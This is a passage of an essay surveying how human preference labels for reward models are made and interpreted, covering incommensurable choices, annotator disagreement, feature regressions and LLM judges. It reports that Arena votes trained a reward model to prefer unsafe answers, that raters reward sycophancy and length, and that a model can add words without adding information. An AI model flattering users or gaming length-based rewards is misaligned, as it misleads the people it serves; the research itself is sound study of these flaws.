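*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains that a recorded choice doesn't show how the person made it. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon from the start. They may have found neither city better and picked one arbitrarily. Or they may have been torn at first and formed a preference by deliberating. An annotator may have chosen between the toasts in any of these ways, and the label is "chosen" in every case.

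A scalar reward can't represent the torn annotator correctly, even with plenty of data. Suppose people prefer the improved funny toast to the original 95% of the time, but split evenly when comparing either funny toast with the moving one. In a Bradley–Terry model, an even split means equal scores, so the original funny toast and the moving one should have the same score. The improved toast should then beat the moving one 95% of the time too, but people split evenly. If the model is fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons, it gets all three rates wrong. It predicts that the improved toast beats the original 79% of the time, and that the improved toast beats the moving one and the moving one beats the original 66% of the time each.

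(This pattern doesn't prove that the choice was hard in the philosophers' sense. Two nearly identical toasts make a small improvement easy to spot, and it may simply get lost when the toasts are very different.)

Some interfaces force a choice, like the eight-point scale without a midpoint in Anthropic's early work. A tie button is an improvement, but annotators could press it to mean "these are equally good", "neither is better" or "I don't know". Wang considers adding a separate option for incommensurable pairs but doubts that it would work at scale, because respondents would need conceptual training to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty. That seems right about asking people directly, but a developer could still run the small improvement test on a sample of ties, by improving one response slightly and showing the pair to new annotators. If they prefer the improved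 response, the original two were probably close to equal. If they still report a tie, the developer has a reason to look closer.

### Disagreement and different questions

Two annotators who label the same pair differently may not disagree, because they may be judging the responses in different respects. Chang's *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* gives the example of choosing between the philosophers Ayer and Wittgenstein. Someone who wants philosophical talent should choose Wittgenstein, and someone who wants an entertaining guest for a cocktail party should choose Ayer. A hiring committee and a host who choose differently don't disagree, but two members of the committee who choose differently do, because both are judging philosophical talent.

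Weights make this harder to apply. Chang argues that how much each part contributes to a value is part of what defines that value. If historical knowledge counted for more than originality, the result would be a different value from philosophical talent. So when one annotator puts 70% of the weight on accuracy and another puts 30%, they might be disagreeing about what makes a good medical answer, or they might be applying two different values that they both call "a good answer". A developer couldn't determine which from the labels or the annotators' words.

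Okapal quotes Chang's description of a genuine disagreement, in which two people accept that the same principle or purpose applies but disagree about which item to choose according to it. Two annotators disagree about one value if both think the answer should help an adult treat back pain safely, but they differ on whether A's fuller explanation does that. If one of them was judging which response taught her more about how the drug works, she was answering a different question.

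Two careful people can disagree about which option is better. In Okapal's example, two friends with identical wine cellars follow the same rule for a dinner party: bring the wine that suits the food better, unless the other wine is so much better in quality that suitability stops mattering. One brings a Chablis and the other a Hungarian white, because "suits" and "so much better" are imprecise and neither friend has tasted that year's Hungarian wine. InstructGPT's rule for conflicts has the same form, with an exception for a response that is "much" more helpful and only "slightly" less truthful, so two annotators could follow it faithfully and give opposite labels.

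The difference affects what a developer can do when annotators disagree. If both annotators are told that 3,200 mg is a limit for patients under a doctor's supervision, one who was judging medical quality and had missed the error should change her label, but one who was judging readability has no reason to. A majority vote will often be more reliable than a single annotator if people are judging the same value and their mistakes are independent. If they are answering different questions, the result depends on how many people happened to answer each one.

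## What existing choices reveal about the criteria used

A developer who has thousands of labels but no record of the annotators' reasons can still look for patterns in the choices. The usual method is to describe how the two responses in each pair differ, then fit a regression that predicts the choice from those differences.

This follows naturally from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its attributes. The gap between two scores is then the same weighted sum of the differences between the responses:

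$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots))}$$

Here $d_1$ is how much more of the first attribute response A has than response B, and $w_1$ is that attribute's weight. A single choice between the two ibuprofen answers can't show whether formatting, detail or accuracy decided it. A regression can estimate the weights from thousands of pairs that combine the attributes differently, provided somebody has listed the right attributes.

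It is hard to list the features that might explain annotators' choices. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of 25 features in advance, such as clarity and conciseness, and had GPT-4o infer which of them probably led to each label. But these inferences may not match the annotators' actual reasons, and they can't include a feature that isn't on the list. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derive the list from the responses instead.

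### From pairs of texts to a list of differences

Movva and colleagues use an embedding model to turn each response into 1,536 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They then subtract response B's numbers from response A's. A person can't read the resulting differences, so they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each set of differences from a few recurring components, called features. Each dataset gets 32 features, of which an average of four are active for each pair. A feature is positive if A has more of it and negative if B does.

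Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of what distinguishes the responses, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each fits the description better. If its answers don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature. About 20 of the 32 features remain in a typical dataset.

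Only the last step uses the labels. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count and $\alpha$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta$ estimates how strongly the feature goes with being chosen when the responses are equally long. Because each regression contains only one feature, the effects of related features overlap and can't be added together.

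Movva and colleagues call the features from the first two steps the dataset's *measurable preferences*. These are the ways its responses differ, so they are the only preferences its labels could show. *Expressed preferences* are the measurable preferences that also predict which response people chose. If every answer about painkillers in a dataset gave the correct dose, accuracy about doses would be neither a measurable nor an expressed preference, even if annotators cared about it more than anything else.

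Two datasets with the same instructions can measure different things. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators had to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted to write four answers with "diverse values", and differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A researcher who compared only the labels could easily mistake the effect of these different responses for a difference between the annotators.

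### Which attributes go with being chosen

The table shows some of the effects Movva and colleagues found. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit data consists of comments people wrote on posts.

| Dataset | Attribute of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
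| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Each figure is a response's predicted win rate when it has more of the attribute than the other response, minus its predicted win rate when it has less. Since the order of the responses is random, +19 means the response with more formatting wins about 60% of the time, and −31 means a refusal wins about 35% of the time.

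To see how much of the choice the features explain, Movva and colleagues predicted labels from all the features together and compared the result with a reward model trained on the same data. They measured both by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. A handful of human-readable features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

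Results for individual datasets vary widely around the average. The features achieve 93% of the reward model's improvement on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Some of what annotators rewarded in HH-RLHF probably depended on the prompt, which the features leave out. When the researchers let the effect of a response's embedding vary with the prompt, AUC on that dataset rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

The datasets also conflict. Movva and colleagues compared the five directly by having a language model mark the same 12 attributes in 10,000 response pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage on Arena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the 12 attributes.

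The comparison can't establish whether these groups of people have different criteria or whether the wording of the question changed their choices, because the prompts, the people and the source of the responses all changed along with the question. Reddit is an extreme case because nobody asked the voters which comment was the better answer. A comment there counts as preferred if it has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other comment, and people can upvote a joke without thinking it the better answer. Still, a reward model trained on all five datasets would have to learn from some labels that reward jokes and others that penalize them.

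### Reversing Arena's votes against refusals

The strongest effect on Arena is a preference against refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was most active, Movva and colleagues found that one model declined a toxic request and voters overwhelmingly chose the other model's response, which often contained unsafe content.

To test how these votes affect a reward model, the researchers trained one on the Arena data and measured it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models give the best response the highest score. The model got 8.9% right, compared with 25% for random picking. The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, and trained again. The safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the rest of the test, which includes mathematics and following instructions.

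This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the labels and the reward model's behavior changed with them. A score so far below chance also suggests that the first reward model had learned to prefer unsafe answers, and wasn't merely bad at recognizing safe ones. But the experiment tests only what a reward model learns from the votes, so it doesn't show why people cast them.

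Swapping the labels also changes what they record. An Arena visitor who asks for an erotic story and votes for the model that wrote one has probably reported a preference accurately. Reversing the vote replaces that preference with the developer's judgment about what a model should do. A developer may have good reasons to do this, but it doesn't correct a mistake. The preprint *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the pairs. Several involve sexual requests that most developers would want a model to refuse. In another, the user asks the model to write an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers, and refusing is less clearly the better response.

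After reversing the 1,000 votes, Movva and colleagues recalculated the Elo scores that Arena uses to rank models, and the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its original position partly reflected how often it refused requests.

### Differences between annotators of the same data

Opposite preferences can cancel out in an average effect. If half the annotators like an attribute and the other half dislike it equally, its estimated effect in the regression is zero.

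The Community Alignment dataset records which annotator made each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate effect for each person. Annotators differed most over whether an answer should be in paragraphs or a list. In the model, which assumes the effects follow a bell curve, paragraphs had an average effect of −0.37 on the scale of $\beta$, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators. The researchers estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, although lists usually won in the dataset.

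Annotators' other choices also became more predictable when the researchers estimated each person's taste for paragraphs or lists from up to 16 of their conversations, as one would expect if criteria differ between people. The gain in AUC was only about 1%, but the researchers personalized a single feature and had few labels per person, so the result doesn't rule out larger differences between annotators overall.

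Another way to compare people is to have them label the same pairs, so that differences between the responses can't explain differences between the labels. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Feedback Forensics* using MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair. A language model marked which response had more of each trait on a fixed list, and the researchers measured how closely the annotators' choices matched the model's marks, on a scale from −1 to 1. All the groups favored longer answers, with scores of 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert labels and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo.

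Expertise seems to have affected the strength of the preferences more than their direction. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and the AI judge may rely on simpler rules of thumb. That is plausible, but experts might also notice errors that matter more to them than length, or they might be less consistent.

### From choices to written principles

Other researchers have tried to summarize a dataset as a list of rules. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce feedback for training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, deriving principles from feedback.

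A language model reads a pair of responses and the label showing which one was preferred, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs in the dataset, recording which response it favors or whether it is irrelevant. The researchers score each principle by the number of labels it matches minus the number it contradicts, and keep the highest-scoring ones as a "constitution". To test this list, a language model tries to reproduce the original labels using only the principles in it.

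On AlpacaEval, a general dataset of human preferences, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as when asked to choose the "best" output. That result is hard to interpret, since GPT-4o already agreed with most of the labels and could have ignored the principles. A harder test was to reverse every label and derive a new constitution from them. On pairs not used to write that constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without it and 66% with it, so the principles clearly carried information about the choices.

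Principles inferred from existing choices don't necessarily describe anyone's reasoning. One principle that Findeis and colleagues' method proposed was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", and it matched 57% of the Arena choices to which it applied. It is very unlikely that visitors to Arena wanted answers that were too long. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well.

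Even a correct list of principles would not show how much weight each one carries. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied constitutions for three datasets in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. More careful wording raised agreement to 78%.

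Clifford and colleagues also found that different language models, applying the same principle to the same pair, chose the same response about 73% of the time. One model made the same choice on repeated runs about 81% of the time, so noise explains some but not all of the disagreement between models.

### AI judges and people on the same pairs

LLM judges may interpret an unspecified "better" differently from people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applies the sparse autoencoder method to more than 27,000 response pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM, and compares the human choices with those made by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

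People and models agreed on roughly 70% of pairs. Fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request had an effect on a response's win rate that was about six points less favorable when GPT-5.1 or Claude judged than when people did. All three models favored responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over those that focused on flexibility and uncertainty, while people slightly favored the latter.

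Because people and models judged identical pairs, these differences are more informative than differences between whole datasets. But the named features account for only part of the models' choices. They miss most of what made GPT-5.1's choices predictable, achieving an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a neural network trained on embeddings of the prompts and responses.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on Reddit comments about legal problems and academic life. It agreed with the upvotes only about 30% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Reddit users and GPT-5.1 may have had nearly opposite tastes, but a result this far below chance could also come from a processing mistake, such as reversed labels. Until someone rules that out, the Reddit findings deserve less confidence than those on the main dataset.

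### When a predictor stands for something else

None of these studies shows that an attribute caused the choice, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, and as Findeis and colleagues do in both of their papers. An attribute can predict choices because people value it, because it influences them even though they don't value it, or because it tends to occur with something else they value.

Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, and pick the more accurate response 80% of the time. Suppose also that the response with more formatting is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs, perhaps because better models use more headings. The more heavily formatted response then wins in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of pairs. By the measure in the table, formatting would gain 24 points, more than it does on Arena, even though no annotator cares about it. Controlling for length wouldn't help, because the two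 responses could be equally long.

Including accuracy in the regression would help, but Movva and colleagues couldn't easily do that. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. For example, changing the daily limit in response A from 3,200 mg to 1,200 mg would make it much safer but barely change its embedding. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues instead had a language model judge which response was more factually correct. On Arena, correctness was associated with being chosen (0.11), though less strongly than formatting (0.17) or length (0.16). Any errors the language model missed would make correctness look less important than it was.

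Movva and colleagues give a real example of a misleading predictor. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability counted 34 points against a response, probably because the annotators were rejecting answers that wandered off the subject. One user wanted ideas for a stylish outfit for a formal event, and the rejected answer began by saying that sustainability should come first. Another wanted help building a website as a beginner and got advice about the environmental impact of web hosting. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning.

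Relevance depends on both the response and its prompt, so a method that examines only responses can't easily represent it. It can detect a topic that the irrelevant answers share, such as sustainability. A reward model also receives the prompt, so it could in principle learn to tell irrelevance apart from the topic. If it learns to penalize the topic instead, it will also give a lower score to an answer about sustainability when the user asked about sustainability.

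## What annotators say matters to them and what they reward

The most direct way to find out what an annotator was comparing is to ask her. She could say in advance which qualities matter to her, or explain a choice after making it. She could be mistaken either way, so a researcher also needs to check her answers against her actual judgments.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what annotators say matters to them and how they rate replies. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first completed a survey in which they used sliders to show how far they agreed with statements like "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Then they typed their own prompts, and up to four of 21 models replied. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.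 After the conversation, they rated how well their favorite reply had done on the same attributes as in the survey, and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it.

Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, so the rating slider, like a question about which response is "better", leaves the standard unspecified. Any two scores for the same prompt can also be turned into a preference label.

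On average, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100, factuality at 89 and good writing at 87. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, which they rated at 54 on average. The first three scores are so high that they show participants value all three qualities, but are little help in determining which they would favor when, for example, helpfulness and factuality conflict.

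### What raised the ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to test whether people reward what they say they value. They analyzed 29,347 opening responses rated by 1,396 participants. They compared only responses to the same prompt rated by the same person, so a generous rater or an easy prompt couldn't create an effect. They also adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen.

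The researchers measured twelve features of each text. Seven stood in for the attributes in the survey. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalized words, and for safety they counted phrases such as "please be careful". The other five, including length, were not in the survey. The table shows some of the results.

| Feature of the text | Survey attribute it stands in for | Rating points per standard deviation |
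|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Length had the largest effect, at 5.56 points, even though PRISM had told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer. That advantage is modest compared with the 52 points between the best and worst responses in a typical conversation. The model's identity and the response's screen position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to only 25.6%. Most of the variation came from noise or from something these features don't capture.

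### Stated priorities and two measures of the same attribute

If people reward what they say they value, participants who say they prioritize safety should reward safe responses more than other participants do. Chen and colleagues tested this for all seven attributes. Because participants set so many sliders near the top, they used each person's relative priorities, meaning how far that person rated an attribute above or below their average.

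When attributes were measured by text features, a higher stated priority carried no extra weight in ratings on average (0.00 rating points). The extra weight was 0.85 points when attributes were measured by reputation, which is the average of what other participants had said about each model's performance on, say, factuality. People who cared relatively more about factuality did give higher ratings to models that other people found factual. A third measure, which combined all twelve text features weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions, gave an extra weight of 0.33 points, which was not clearly different from either of the other two estimates.

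(The 0.85 is a number of rating points and not a correlation. It is the extra weight for each standard deviation of stated priority, and it is small next to the 5.56 points for length.)

People's ratings seem to follow their specific priorities, not just a general preference among careful participants for models with a good reputation for everything. The two are hard to separate because models' reputations for different attributes were closely related, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. But when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong reputation, such as factuality with creativity, the effect averaged −0.06. When they removed each model's overall reputation and kept only its particular strengths, 0.29 points remained, which is probably the fairest estimate of how closely ratings follow specific priorities.

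The text features seem to have failed mainly because they were poor measures. Caution phrases were almost unrelated to how safe participants thought a response was, and the density of numbers and names was almost unrelated to how factual they thought it was. So the near-zero weight on caution phrases is not evidence that participants were indifferent to safety, and the 0.00 is not evidence that they were unaware of their own priorities.

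### Do annotators "really" judge length?

Chen and colleagues interpret their results with the lens model, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied to human judgment in the 1950s. In this model, a judge can't observe a quality directly and infers it from visible cues. For example, a shopper who wants a juicy melon picks the heaviest one because she uses weight as a sign of juice. Weight would predict her choices very well, but it would be odd to conclude that she values heaviness.

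Length may work the same way for annotators. In PRISM, participants thought longer responses were more factual and more informative, and thought responses with lists and headings were more helpful. (These associations were weak, at 0.09 and 0.07 on a standardized scale, so the features account for only a little of what people perceived.)

The charge that annotators "really" judge length combines two claims: that length affects their verdicts, which the evidence supports, and that length is their covering value, which doesn't follow. An annotator who chooses response A because it looks thorough is comparing the two on thoroughness, or perhaps on medical quality. She may use exactly the criterion the developer wanted and still choose the response with the dangerous limit because the cues misled her.

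Showing annotators that a long answer repeats itself could reveal whether they use length as a sign of information or simply like long answers. Only those who use it as a sign would have a reason to change their minds. PRISM's data can't provide this test. Its participants also described only their favorite response, after the conversation ended, so some may have called it informative because they already liked it.

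The distinction matters less for a reward model because its scores will rise with length either way, and a language model trained on those scores can add words without adding information.

### Asking about length directly

Participants could also comment on each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched the comments for explicit requests and found that 24% of participants had asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once, and 7% for shorter ones.

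Participants who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings. The fitted line predicts a weight 6.16 points lower for someone who asked in all their other conversations, enough to cancel the average bonus for length, though hardly anyone asked that often. The effect was smaller but still clear, at 3.50 points, when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. The measure is crude because the search rules missed roughly four-fifths of the requests that a human reader would have found.

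Participants' relative priorities among the seven survey attributes, by contrast, had no detectable relation to how much they rewarded length. People can apparently report something useful about a concrete feature, but a developer who wants to know about length should ask about it directly rather than about informativeness.

Personal information was much less useful for predicting individual choices. A model that treated all participants alike put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order. Adding people's comments about length and formatting raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their stated priorities didn't detectably help. Replacing the original model with a more flexible one that also used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

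People differ in how much they favor longer responses. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length averages 0.23 on a standardized scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar responses. These participants are hard to identify. Weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had a correlation of only about 0.02 with weights from the other half, because the typical participant held six conversations and the weights also changed from one conversation to the next.

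### The same people two years later

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after almost two years. They showed each person what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged people to agree. When given the chance, 47% edited what they had written, but most edits were small.

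The participants then compared four models without knowing which was which. The standard model was a small version of Llama, Meta's open model. The researchers had trained a second model on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third that also adapted to each person's own ratings. The fourth received a description of the participant, based either on demographics or on a summary that included their stated preferences.

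Based on the first reply, participants chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the standard model 22.0%, and the one given a written description of the user 17.7%. Most of the benefit of training came from other people's ratings. Adding the description made the model less popular than the standard one, largely because its answers were shorter. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. Kirk and colleagues used only small open models, and stronger ones might make better use of a description.

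Participants also rewarded sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. A language model scored the conversations for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, holding length and three other traits constant. Under the lens model, a preference for length is easier to justify than a preference for sycophancy, because longer answers often contain more information, but agreeing with the user doesn't make an answer more likely to be right.

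What people reward also depends on how researchers measure it. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. Their behavior, such as which model they wrote to first, matched their explicit judgments in 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. A mismatch between stated priorities and ratings may therefore partly reflect unreliable ratings.

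Results from creative writing suggest that a longer record of choices helps in predicting individual taste. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers answered 34 survey questions about their reading and then chose between 100 pairs of short passages. The survey answers were of limited use in predicting the choices, but a model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%. Individual taste may be easier to learn in this setting because every choice concerned the same kind of text, whereas PRISM participants could ask about anything.

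### What an annotator can report

For decades, psychologists have doubted people's explanations of their own judgments. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that these explanations often draw on plausible theories about what should have mattered. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had already found that the weights people say they give to different factors only partly match the weights inferred from their judgments.

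In PRISM, participants who said they chose a response because it was helpful usually also rated it as helpful. Chen and colleagues found a standardized association of 0.55 between a reason and the matching perception, but only about 0.03 between a reason and the response's length. Participants could name the quality they thought they saw, but we can learn very little from their reasons about the response features that went with it.

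Self-report is still useful evidence about the covering value. The shopper can say that she wanted a juicy melon even if she doesn't realize that she chose by weight. If one annotator says she wanted the safest advice and another says he wanted to learn how ibuprofen works, a developer has good reason to think they were answering different questions. Neither report shows that the chosen response was safer or more instructive.

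People may find some of their standards hard to put into words. Chung and colleagues asked only for a choice partly because non-experts can struggle to explain their criteria for good writing. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's preferences explicit criteria miss, using real decisions such as prizes, paper acceptances and upvotes. They compared predictions from written criteria and computer programs with predictions from a model trained on the texts themselves. The written criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the preference that people shared in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review.

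Algorithms found those criteria by searching through many examples, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on what an annotator could report than an estimate of what she would. The remainder could be a shared value that nobody has named, of the kind Chang describes. Spangher and colleagues have ruled out some other explanations, but they say they haven't shown that this one is correct.

Annotators may sometimes have no criterion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Asking these annotators for their reasons might not reveal the problem, because experiments have shown that people readily explain choices they never made. Asking them to judge the same pair again would be a better test.

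## Why annotators disagree about which response is better

Stiennon and colleagues found that when two annotators compared the same pair of summaries for OpenAI, they chose the same one 72% of the time. Two people guessing would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI had trained these annotators and kept checking their work, so people with less guidance might well agree less often.

An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree. If two annotators compare responses about ibuprofen and one picks B while the other picks A, the second may have been careless, may have missed the error in A, or may have noticed it and still given more weight to completeness. The two annotators have different priorities only in the last case.

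Quite different situations would all produce agreement of about 72%:

- Everyone applies the same standard, but each annotator makes a mistake on 17% of pairs. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.83² + 0.17² of the time.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair 17% of annotators have priorities that favor the other response.
- Annotators all agree on 44% of pairs and split evenly on the rest.

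Stiennon and colleagues found that, where they had enough labels, replacing one annotator's choice with the majority choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority vote wouldn't have helped if people split evenly on some pairs and agreed on all the others, so that can't be the whole explanation. If everyone shared a standard and made independent mistakes, agreement should have risen to about 78%, which is close to the actual result. But a majority outvotes an annotator with unusual priorities just as it outvotes one who makes a mistake, so we would also expect about 78% if the disagreement came from unusual priorities.

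Collecting more labels on each pair shows which pairs people disagree about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, and how evenly annotators split varied widely from pair to pair. But to learn why people disagree, researchers need to know what each annotator noticed in the responses as well as which one they chose.

### Separating perception from prioritization

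*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a comparison into two steps. A judge first works out how the responses differ on individual attributes, such as clarity or level of detail (perception), then weighs those differences and picks a winner (prioritization).

The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 LLM judges compare each pair overall and on 87 attributes. Each model made every attribute comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped. The researchers counted a comparison only if the model gave the same answer both times. They left two small models out of the main analysis because both usually picked the response shown second.

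Among the other 19, two judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. Cao and colleagues call this a "hidden consensus" because the models often identified the same differences but disagreed about which response was better.

Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs that the models had disagreed on. They agreed on 57.6% of overall verdicts, not much better than guessing, but on 92.8% of attribute comparisons.

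One pair answers the question "What's the best home workout routine?" Response A explains that it depends on the person's weight, fitness and training history, and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer. Response B lists six exercises, including squats and chin-ups, and mentions some cardio. All 21 models judged B more specific, and 18 judged A more insightful (the other three gave no consistent answer). Yet 10 chose A overall and 11 chose B.

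Judges weighting specificity and insight differently would explain this split. A judge that gives more weight to specificity would tend to choose B, and one that gives more weight to insight would tend to choose A.

People were less divided about the workout, where six of the seven raters chose B. A better example of human disagreement is a request for something to make with leftover bananas other than banana bread. One response lists several ideas, and the other describes how the writer's mother used to make banana popsicles. All seven found the first broader and the second better at storytelling, but three preferred the first, two the second, and two didn't pick either.

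Cao and colleagues estimated each model judge's weights by fitting a regression that predicted the judge's overall choices from its attribute judgments. To check whether the weights were stable, they fitted them separately on two halves of the data. Each judge's two sets of weights matched closely, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Weights from different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. If all the judges had shared the same weights, estimation error would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.94.

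The weights still differed when the researchers replaced each judge's attribute judgments with the majority view of all 19 judges. In that analysis, every judge gave correctness a positive weight, but Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, gave more weight to following instructions, and the older Gemma 3 27B gave more to empathy.

### How much weights explain

This is good evidence that LLM judges have different and fairly stable priorities. It is weaker evidence that priorities cause most of their disagreement.

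One reason is that the model judges agreed least about some of the attributes that mattered most. Across all 21 judges, those who chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy in 64.2% of comparisons, on whether the final answer was correct in 66.0%, and on length in 92.5%. Judges can easily see which answer about ibuprofen is longer, but they may well disagree about which is more accurate.

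The filter also makes the judges' perceptions look more uniform than they are. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a consistent answer on only 22% of attribute comparisons, so the 85.9% agreement figure leaves out most of the cases in which at least one of them was unsure. The overall verdicts were not filtered, because each model gave them only once. When Cao and colleagues also used a single reading of each attribute, the gap disappeared, with agreement at 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on overall verdicts.

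In another test, Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's choices after replacing either its attribute judgments or its weights with those of one particular model. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.9% when they replaced the attribute judgments and to 79.9% when they replaced the weights. They warn that the two replacements aren't comparable in size, so the results don't prove that perception matters more than priorities, but they do make it hard to argue that judges differ only in their priorities.

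Fitting the weights to the labels in each dataset, while keeping the models' attribute judgments fixed, raised the judges' agreement with the labels from 63.5% to 68.5% across 11 datasets of human or AI preferences. Nearly a third of the labels still didn't match. One set of weights per dataset can't adapt to each prompt, and some labels may be wrong.

The human results need even more caution. The researchers picked the pairs because the models disagreed about them and the differences were easy to inspect, then asked raters about only two or three attributes for each. The raters also gave their overall preference first, which may have influenced their answers about the attributes. The results show that people can agree about how two responses differ and still prefer different ones, but not how often this happens in ordinary annotation.

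### What divides people in ordinary preference data

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement by reading pairs of responses that had divided annotators. The pairs came from MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as divided if annotators favored different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

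The table shows the main causes the researchers identified. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

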